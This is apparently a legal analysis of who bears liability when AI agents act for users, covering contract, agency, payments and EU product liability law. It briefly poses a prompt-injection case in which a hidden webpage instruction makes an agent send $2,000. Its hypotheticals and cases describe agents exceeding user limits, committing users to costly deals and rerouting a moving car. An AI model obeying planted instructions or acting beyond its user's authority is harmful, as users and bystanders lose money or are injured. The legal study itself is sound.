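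Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. A court can set aside a contract on this ground if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Since a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. Quoine had to show that the programmer realised only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and that he meant to take advantage of this. He had chosen the price as a precaution, so the trades stood.

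Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it made little sense to ask what the programmer knew, since he wasn't watching the trades. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. He believed such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The programs in the case were deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing with the same input, so the majority could treat the programmer's intentions as a guide to what the program did. That is much harder with an agent built on a language model, because nobody at the model developer or the agent provider decided anything about cancellation fees at tyre shops.

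Suppose a typing error on the shop's page turned the £60 fee into £6,000, and Maya's agent accepted it. Leaving consumer law aside, the majority's test might bind her, because whoever set up the page didn't know about the error and wasn't trying to exploit it. Mance's test would release her, because any shop owner who saw the booking would realise she couldn't have meant to accept such a fee. His approach suits AI agents better, since it doesn't depend on finding a person who foresaw the transaction. But it gives traders less certainty, because they could lose a profitable deal afterwards.

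### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law has dealt for centuries with people who exceed their instructions. A legal agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, including what the agent reasonably understands the instructions to imply. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9:00 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned price, but the delivery was urgent and the courier was a common choice, so the assistant probably had authority to use it. A principal who gives broad instructions is bound by the agent's reasonable choices, even though the principal may regret giving them.

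Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads an outsider to believe. Suppose a garage owner privately tells her manager never to spend more than £500 on stock, and the manager orders £800 of tyres from the usual supplier. The supplier doesn't know about the limit and has dealt with the manager for years, so the owner must pay. She can then claim against the manager for disobeying her. The supplier's belief has to rest on the owner's conduct, such as giving the manager the job, and not on the manager's word alone.

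According to Baker McKenzie, applying these tests to AI agents raises the questions of which permissions, credentials and instructions a person gave the agent, and how they presented its authority to others. Maya gave her agent a browser already logged in to her account. To the shop, that is strong evidence of authority, even if she had privately told the agent to accept no fee above £20.

But her agent is software, so it can't be a legal agent. It can't consent to act for her, as agency law requires, and it has no money to pay her if it breaches a legal agent's duties of loyalty and care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

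### Whether to borrow agency law for software

Treating an agent purely as an instrument can be harsh on its user, who may have to answer for everything it does, however strange. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White made this argument in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They thought courts should apply the rules on authority to software, so that a user would be bound by contracts within the authority she gave the software or appeared to give it, but not by its every erratic act. They answered the objection that software isn't a person by pointing out that Roman slaves weren't legal persons either, yet could make contracts for their masters.

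Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, think it is a mistake to equate software agents with legal agents. A human legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, whereas software is a tool that extends what its user can do. Agency law also controls people through incentives such as dismissal and damages, which don't work on a program. And if courts start to treat software as a legal agent, they may eventually give it legal personality, which companies could use to avoid liability. Chopra and White expected the law to move towards personhood for software as it became more independent.

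Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. APIs can restrict what an agent can do. Developers can train models to respect duties that human agents owe, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest. Agents can also explain an action before taking it, so that the user can stop it.

Their technical answer is less convincing for agents like Maya's, because logins and access tokens often permit far more than the user wants. Training makes disloyal or careless choices less common, but a court still needs a rule for the ones that happen.

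On contracts, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A court could limit what the other party may rely on without treating the software as a person. UNCITRAL's article on unexpected actions sets such a limit. Like apparent authority, it depends on what the other party had reason to believe.

Borrowing the authority tests would still leave a gap that Desai and Riedl are right to worry about. The garage owner could recover her money from the manager who disobeyed her, but Maya can't recover hers from software. If the user must honour a contract that her agent made against her instructions, the company that supplied the agent is the natural party for her to recover her loss from.

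### Businesses that blame their software

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

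In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

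The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned misleading information, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. But the reasoning would easily apply to the tyre shop. If the shop's agent had told Maya's agent that she could cancel for free, the shop could hardly charge her £60 and blame the software.

California has turned part of this reasoning into a statute, AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. According to Baker McKenzie, defendants can still bring evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault.

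AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If Maya sued a provider in California, it could still argue that her vague instruction caused the problem, that the shop had hidden the fee, or that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. The last argument could restore much of the autonomy defense that the statute excludes, because the more unpredictable an agent is, the easier it may be to argue that a particular mistake was unforeseeable. The statute also covers people who use AI, so Maya couldn't use her agent's autonomy as a defense either if someone sued her in California.

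### The banks' new terms

By October 2026, banks had found personal AI agents at work inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Several US banks have since used their terms to make customers responsible for what these agents do. In November, Citi added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. It warns customers against using them at all. If a customer lets one into her account anyway:

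- Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorised by her, even if it contradicts her instructions.
- If the login details she gave the agent leak, Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorised too.
- Citi has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority, and she must monitor it herself.
- Citi may block the agent at any time without notice.

Citi's terms make the customer responsible when an agent misunderstands her or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi defines an AI agent broadly enough to include software that takes "non-autonomous" action for a customer, so the definition might cover an ordinary budgeting app. But these terms don't apply to tools that Citi provides. A customer therefore takes on more risk if she pays a bill with an outside agent than if she uses Citi's own.

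*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* describes a milder change from 24 November, under which requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

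The banks already had general rules about shared logins. Under PNC's *Digital Services Agreement* of July 2025, a customer who lets "any other person" use her login is responsible for all the transactions that person authorises. Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, in a version from before the November warning, make a customer responsible for a third party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". Both rules fit people better than software, and a customer could argue that a program is neither a person nor a third party. Banks therefore have good reason to mention AI agents explicitly.

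Banks also have a reasonable case for refusing to pay, because they receive a correct password and have no record of what the customer told her agent. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (January 2026) warned that purchases by AI agents could dramatically increase what US banks owe under federal payment law. In *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Collins (2026) sums up the banks' advice as telling customers to stop giving agents financial details.

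But customers can't negotiate these terms. IMDA's working group expected that, if markets are left alone, consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of the risk. It proposed studying simpler ways to resolve disputes, legal presumptions that favour the weaker party, and special liability rules for particular industries, which already exist for payments.

### Unauthorised payments in US law

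In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it "without actual authority" and the customer receives no benefit, a definition that Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* repeats. A customer whose login is stolen loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, and generally at most $500 if she reports it later. If she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, she may bear all the later losses. Business accounts don't get this protection.

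A user may have to bear the loss when her agent pays too much or pays the wrong person, even though the agent seems to lack actual authority to do so. Under Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Under the regulation's official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave.

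The rule refers to "a person", so it is unclear how it applies to software. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, which would mean she made the payment herself. Or it could treat the agent provider as the person to whom she gave her login, and the exclusion would apply. Either way, a payment that the agent's credentials allowed but that went against her instructions probably isn't unauthorised under US law.

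Citi's rule on leaked logins is more doubtful. A customer whose password is stolen from her agent provider never gave it to the thieves, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. Customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, and a bank can't raise the $50 and $500 limits because a customer was careless. Those limits would therefore probably override Citi's terms for a consumer's account. A small business that banks with Citi wouldn't have this protection.

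Prompt injection falls between these cases. Suppose a hidden instruction on a webpage makes an agent send $2,000 to a stranger. The bank would argue that the customer gave the agent access to her account. She would argue that the stranger initiated the transfer and that she never gave the stranger access. Neither Regulation E nor its commentary addresses an agent that follows someone else's instructions.

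A separate US rule for credit cards treats a charge as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that shops with a card its user supplied will often have at least apparent authority.

### Unauthorised payments in EU and British law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. If she denies this, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and its record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35.

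A user can consent to a payment in the agreed form even if it breaks the instructions they gave their agent. Banks usually have to verify online payments with two separate checks, such as a password and a phone, and the approval must relate to a specific amount and payee. If Maya approves £60 to the tyre shop in her banking app, she has authorised the payment, even if she told her agent not to go above £20.

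If the agent can complete a payment without Maya, the answer is less clear. She could argue that she never consented to that payment. Her bank could reply that she consented by giving the agent the means to pay, or that doing so was grossly negligent. The directive and the British regulations don't mention AI agents, so a court would have to decide. A signed payment mandate with a £20 ceiling would help her, because the bank could then check her limit as well as her login.

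### Maya's £60

For Maya, British consumer law may matter more than any of this. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces much of it, published *Agentic AI and consumers* in 2026, and IMDA refers to it for how that law might apply to agents. The CMA starts from the principle that businesses have the same duties to consumers whether they use staff or AI agents, so a ban on misleading customers still applies to a shop when its agent misleads them. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches, without going to court first.

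These duties protect consumers from businesses, and they apply to both the tyre shop and Maya's agent provider. They don't release Maya from a fair contract just because her agent chose badly. Whether she is bound depends largely on what she told her agent and what the shop could have known.

| What happened | Does Maya owe the shop £60? | Could she recover it from her agent provider? |
|---|---|---|
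| She set no limit, and the shop displayed the fee clearly. | Probably. A modest cancellation fee is a normal part of a booking. | Probably not, unless the provider had promised that the agent would ask first. |
| She set a £20 limit but only her agent received it. | Probably. The shop saw an ordinary booking from her account. | Quite possibly, because the agent broke a clear instruction. |
| Her agent passed the £20 limit on to the shop's agent, which ignored it. | Doubtful. The shop had the limit in its own system. | She may not need to. |
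| The shop hid the fee. | Probably not. | She may not need to. |

The third case is the most difficult. If a human receptionist had read Maya's limit, a court would normally treat the shop as knowing about it. But no person at the shop read the message its agent received. A court following the *Quoine* majority might consider only what the agent's programmer knew, and the programmer knew nothing about Maya. The shop would probably lose under UNCITRAL's model law, because a business that uses an agent to read its messages can reasonably be expected to know what they contain. That result is better because otherwise a business could avoid knowing about its customers' limits by having software read them.

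Two older British rules could release Maya whatever she told her agent. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer isn't bound by an online order unless the order button makes clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. A button marked "Continue" arguably doesn't. The same regulations usually give people 14 days to cancel a service they bought online, which includes tyre fitting but not hotel stays or car hire for set dates. If Maya had cancelled before the shop started work, it probably couldn't have charged her the £60. Her position is weaker if she just didn't turn up.

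When Maya does owe the fee, her claim against the agent provider depends on their contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a paid service with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't exclude that duty in its terms. If the agent exceeded a plain £20 limit, that is good evidence of a breach, but Maya would have to prove what she told it, probably from the provider's own log. Few people would go to court over £60, so users will probably bear most of these losses unless the provider refunds them voluntarily.

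## Product liability for the agent and for the machine it operates

The injured cyclist has no agreement to rely on, unlike Maya, who can argue with the tyre shop and her agent provider about what they agreed. But a product liability claim requires only a defect that caused the injury, not a contract or proof of carelessness. The cyclist's lawyers would therefore look for a defect in the agent, the model inside it, or the car.

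### Kinds of defect, and how courts test a design

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design. For example, a provider might design its agent to ask the user before rerouting a moving car, but ship one release with the wrong settings file, so that it never asks. A product has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, as it might be if the provider gave the agent no way to check whether the car was moving. A product has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe. For example, the provider might know that its agent keeps asking questions during a transition demand but not tell users how to silence it.

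Manufacturing defects are rare in software because the copies are identical. Agents complicate this a little, since the same agent may ask for permission on Monday and act without it on Tuesday. A claimant might call Tuesday's run a manufacturing defect, which would spare them from arguing about how the provider should have designed the agent. The provider would reply that it sold the same model on both days and that the variation is part of the design. The provider is probably right, so most disputes about agents will be about design.

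Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. If someone asks an agent to switch off everything in the house for the night and it also switches off the smoke alarms, a jury can find the agent defective without an engineer's testimony. The test works less well when people have no settled expectations, and few people have any view on what an agent should do during a transition demand, when an automated vehicle asks its driver to take over.

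Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a feasible alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost, including any lost usefulness. Suppose a check on whether the car is moving would cost the provider £300,000 a year and cause delays that cost users the equivalent of another £200,000. If the check prevented one injury every two years, and each injury caused £2 million of harm on average, it would avert £1 million of harm a year for £500,000. An agent without the check would then be defective. In a real case, experts would dispute these figures.

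The claimant usually has to specify a better design. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that suggests some candidates, including verifying constraints before acting and keeping logs that investigators can use.

### Software as a product under Directive 2024/2853

The EU rewrote its product liability law in Directive 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

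Lawyers argued about whether software was a product under the 1985 law that the new directive replaces. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and whether the customer pays for it or a business supplies it for free. Anyone who develops software counts as a manufacturer, and the preamble specifically includes providers of AI systems. Information is not a product, so a publisher isn't liable under these rules for a mistake in an e-book.

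The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. But a provider that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software. If a hobbyist publishes a free tool for unlocking cars and a company sells an agent containing it, the company could face a claim under the directive for a defect in the tool, but the hobbyist could not.

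The directive has one test for every kind of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may fairly demand, so a provider can't lower it by telling customers that agents make mistakes. A list of warnings also can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Several of the factors a court must consider could have been written for Maya's morning:

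- the reasonably foreseeable use of the product, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as the behaviour of a machine's user who isn't concentrating;
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through a connection;
- the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.

Under the second factor, a carmaker that publishes an API can't test only the car. It also has to consider what other companies' software is likely to send. Likewise, the agent provider has to consider the systems its agent is likely to connect to.

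### The maker's control over connections and updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the product left the factory. That defence makes less sense for a car or an agent whose manufacturer updates its software every few weeks. Under the new directive, a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later software introduces and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. If the owner doesn't install an available safety update, the manufacturer has a defence.

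Control also extends to some software from other companies. If a carmaker builds another company's assistant into its dashboard and advertises it as a feature, the assistant is a component of the car. The carmaker is then liable if a defect in the assistant injures someone. The preamble gives the similar example of a voice-assistant service that people use to control a product.

Maya's agent is a harder case because she connected it herself. A manufacturer must authorise or consent to a connection before the connected software comes within its control. Making the connection technically possible isn't enough, and neither is recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. A carmaker that approves individual apps, issues their access tokens and decides which commands each may send has arguably authorised the connection, though it could respond that its API only makes the connection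 technically possible. If a court found that the carmaker had authorised the connection, the carmaker could be liable for a defect in the agent even if the car itself had none.

This rule gives carmakers a reason not to vet agents before letting them connect. Vetting makes customers safer, but it strengthens the argument that the carmaker consented to the agents it approved. A carmaker that lets any agent connect has a better claim that it consented to none, though it would still have to show that the car was safe with the agents people could be expected to use. That requirement should discourage carmakers from allowing unrestricted access.

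### Whom an injured person can sue

The manufacturer is the main defendant. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product that another firm made, so a phone network that sold a rebranded agent would be liable for the agent's defects. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the latter consented to the component's inclusion.

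Many agent providers are outside the EU, in which case an injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the person can sue a company that handled two or more of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product, though this is little help if the product was downloaded. A distributor becomes liable if it can't identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads customers to think it supplies the product itself. Someone who downloads an agent directly from a foreign company's website may have nobody in the EU to sue.

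A business that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. Januschewsky also builds desktop tools for personal use and regards them as outside the rules because they never go on the market. A business may not be able to rely on that reasoning, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and the rules also apply to a product that a business puts into service without selling it. If the tyre shop had built its own agent and a defect in it had injured somebody, the shop could be liable as the manufacturer.

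If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. Suppose a court finds both the agent and the car defective and sets the cyclist's damages at €400,000. The cyclist can collect all of it from the carmaker, which then has to pursue the agent provider for its share. If the provider has gone bankrupt, the carmaker bears that share too. The companies can divide the cost by contract, but no contract can reduce what the cyclist receives.

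### Getting the evidence, and what a court may presume

The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because agents are so opaque, this burden could defeat most claims, so the directive eases it in two ways.

First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. According to the preamble, the disclosed evidence can include new documents that the defendant compiles from its existing records. A cyclist might ask for one timeline of every command and prompt instead of several thousand lines of logs.

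Member states are applying this rule differently. Denmark's draft law expressly allowed courts to order newly compiled documents, while Finland's limited them to existing evidence (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated August 2026). The directive's duty to disclose evidence covers only the two sides in the case. A claimant may also have to disclose evidence if the defendant shows a need for it to answer the claim. If the cyclist doesn't sue the tyre shop, national rules determine whether the shop has to hand over its agent's messages.

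Second, in some situations the court must presume a defect or a causal link unless the defendant disproves it:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes | The product was defective |
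| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these is too difficult to prove |

The last row is the most useful to a claimant suing an AI company. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult. The preamble lists machine learning as one source of difficulty. The claimant must still show that a defect is *likely*, and it isn't enough to show that an accident followed an agent's action.

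A car without the required recorder breaks a mandatory rule, so a court can presume that the car is defective. No comparable rule requires Maya's agent to keep a log. If the agent's provider deleted all the records after a week, the provider would have nothing to disclose, and the cyclist couldn't rely on the first two rows of the table.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these limits with the position of bank customers who lose money through an agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

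| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The cyclist's medical bills and lost wages | Yes, because they result from an injury. |
| The cyclist's bicycle | Yes, if the cyclist used it at least partly for private trips. A courier's bicycle used only for work is excluded. |
| Maya's £60 cancellation fee | No. It is a purely financial loss. |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost. |
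| PocketOS's deleted customer database | No. PocketOS is a company and used the data for business. |
| An agent's disclosure of private messages | No, though data-protection law may provide compensation. |

Most of what agents do today involves money and information, so these exclusions rule out many of the most likely complaints. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He couldn't recover that money under the directive, no matter how badly the agent was designed.

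The usual justification is that financial losses can spread without limit. One faulty agent might misprice goods for thousands of traders, each with its own customers and lenders. Financial losses are also easier to allocate by contract than injuries between strangers, such as a driver and a cyclist. The contract argument is weaker for consumers, who can't negotiate their agent provider's terms. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

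### How many countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by 9 December 2026. By August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no public progress that it knew of. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, bringing the total to at least four. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

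If a country is late in putting an EU directive into national law, injured people generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the country does so. Its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but some of the old rules may leave little room for that.

National laws will differ even if countries pass them on time. The directive allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. Countries may exclude this "development risk" defence in some circumstances. Finland plans to continue excluding it, while Germany has kept it. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe the "excessive difficulties" threshold in less demanding terms, which might make it easier for claimants to meet.

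In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical object. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, the Law Commission began a review of the Act in 2025 that includes digital products and AI, while Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive.

### The cyclist's claim under EU law

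Suppose the accident happens in Germany in 2027, and the makers placed the agent and the car on the EU market after the new rules took effect. An older car would normally stay under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update may bring such a car under the new rules, though the directive itself limits this to *substantial* modifications. A routine bug fix wouldn't qualify, but an update that first allowed outside agents to reroute a self-driving car might, if it created a hazard the carmaker hadn't foreseen in its original risk assessment.

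The cyclist's claim against the agent provider would be that the agent had two design defects: it rerouted a moving car without checking whether the car could drive the new route, and it kept asking Maya questions after the car had told her to take over. The cyclist was a bystander who never used the agent, but that makes no difference because the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect. The cyclist would first ask for the provider's test results, which would be strong evidence of a defect if they showed the same behaviour before release.

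Causation would be harder to prove. The provider could argue that Maya might have been just as slow without the agent's questions, since some people take more than 20 seconds to respond to a transition demand. The cyclist could reply that a late takeover is a typical result of distracting someone during a handover, so the court should presume causation. The cyclist's argument is fairly strong if the records show that Maya was answering a question when the demand came, but much weaker if she had already put down her phone.

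The model developer has a better defence. Its model is a component of the agent, and the developer is liable only if the model itself was defective and made the agent defective. A model that often ignored explicit safety limits might meet both conditions. But if the agent provider never gave the model any information about the car's speed, the fault lies in the design of the agent, and the directive exempts a component maker that can prove this. If one company trained the model and built the agent, it is liable as the manufacturer of the agent, whichever part was defective.

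The carmaker's liability depends heavily on how the car stopped. In the earlier version where it braked hard and blocked a cycle lane without hazard lights, the cyclist might have to prove little more than those facts. If the safety rules for the car required hazard lights in that situation, a court would presume the car was defective. The carmaker couldn't reduce its liability to the cyclist by blaming the agent or Maya, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the injured person's claim.

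In the version where the car slowed gently in its lane and the cyclist was following too closely, the cyclist has a much weaker case. The car may not have been defective, and the cyclist's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the damages. The cyclist could still argue that the car should never have accepted a route that required such a late handover. Meeting every regulation wouldn't automatically defeat that argument. Compliance is a defence only if the law's requirements caused the defect, and no law required the car to accept the new destination unchecked.

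A cyclist who can't show a defect in any of these products would need to rely on other rules, including those that require proof of carelessness.

### Is software a product in the United States? *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The United States has no single product liability statute like the directive, and state law governs most claims. Many courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, partly because it can resemble a service or a publication.

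The best-known product liability case involving AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She argued that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

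In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google contributed to the underlying model. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

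The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts may follow the decision but don't have to.

Conway's distinction should favour people injured by agents. Much of a chatbot's harm comes from what its words lead someone to think or do, so its maker can argue that the claim is really about ideas. An agent provider would have more trouble presenting a command that reroutes a car as speech, because the command expresses no idea to anyone. The component claim against Google also suggests that an American cyclist could at least bring a case against Maya's model developer.

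### How a jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

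Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was supposed to watch the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, and a higher court could still reduce the award or reverse the verdict.

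The case shows that a jury can blame a driver for most of an accident and still make the carmaker pay heavily, but the jury's percentages can't be applied directly to Maya's case. A jury might give her a smaller share of the blame than McGee because he had to supervise his car at all times, while she could look away until her level 3 system signaled her to take over. The Florida crash also involved no outside agent, so the jury didn't have to divide a maker's share between two companies.

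For the cyclist, the largest difference from EU law would be whether the maker must also pay the user's share. Florida generally requires each defendant to pay only its own percentage. If a jury set the cyclist's damages at $400,000 and divided them as in *Benavides*, the maker would owe $132,000, and the cyclist would have to seek the other $268,000 from Maya or her insurer. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product would owe the cyclist the whole amount. Some US states also let an injured person collect the full amount from one defendant in certain cases, so the result depends on where the accident happens.

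The cyclist might do better in America in other ways, because pre-trial disclosure is usually broader there and a jury can award punitive damages. But the cyclist may have to identify a practical alternative design, which EU law doesn't formally require, and they couldn't rely on the directive's presumptions.

### A valid but foolish command

When a car does everything its maker promised, but another company's agent tells it to do something foolish, liability depends on what the car could have detected.

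Suppose Maya is having a severe allergic reaction and asks her agent to get her to St Mary's Hospital. The agent mistakenly sends her car to a clinic of the same name 40 minutes away. The car drives there without error, but the delay leaves Maya with a lasting injury. The car isn't defective, because it received an ordinary destination and had no information about her condition. The agent, however, lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, because it had her message and could have found that the clinic had no emergency department.

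The agent's provider might argue that the error was wrong information, which the directive excludes. This argument would be stronger if the agent had only suggested an address and Maya had typed it into the car. Here the agent acted on its own mistake, and according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution".

The command to go to the new tyre-shop entrance differs from the other foolish commands because the car could have found the danger by checking its own map. A useful test is whether the car would have handled the same destination properly if Maya had entered it on the dashboard. If it would have made the same late demand and stopped in the same dangerous place, the defect was already in the car and the agent only exposed it. If the car handles the destination properly only when the driver knows about the change, the carmaker has failed to design for agents that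 change a route without the driver knowing. Either way, the cyclist has a reasonable claim that the car was defective. "Safely executes" has to describe the whole journey, so a car that performs each step correctly but leaves a cyclist injured may not meet that standard.

The carmaker could reply that this makes it responsible for guarding against every bad instruction from someone else's software. It should not have to guard against all of them. Interlocks and route checks can protect against hazards the car can measure, such as its speed or the end of its permitted roads. If the car also had to judge whether Maya should be going to that tyre shop, it would be less useful, and the carmaker would have to learn much more about her life.

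It is less certain whether the agent is defective for sending such a command, because one bad choice doesn't necessarily make a product defective. If the agent had rerouted a million cars safely and contributed to one injury, the provider would cite that safety record in its defence. The cyclist would rely on the directive's preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

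A broad reading of that sentence makes the provider liable for almost any surprising action that injures someone. A narrower reading only prevents the provider from using surprise as an excuse, and the court must still decide whether the agent was as safe as the public could expect. The narrower reading is more convincing because the preamble explains the directive's articles and can't replace the test they contain. Maya's provider might still be liable under that reading. If a simple check on the car's speed and route would have prevented the injury, a good record on other journeys is a poor reason for leaving out the check.

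### What the makers can say in reply

An agent provider can object that general-purpose software has no fixed intended use, so the provider can't test it on every device and task the way a lawnmower maker can test a mower on grass. The provider can also argue that a product isn't defective just because someone used it badly, as when a climber ties a rope to the wrong rock.

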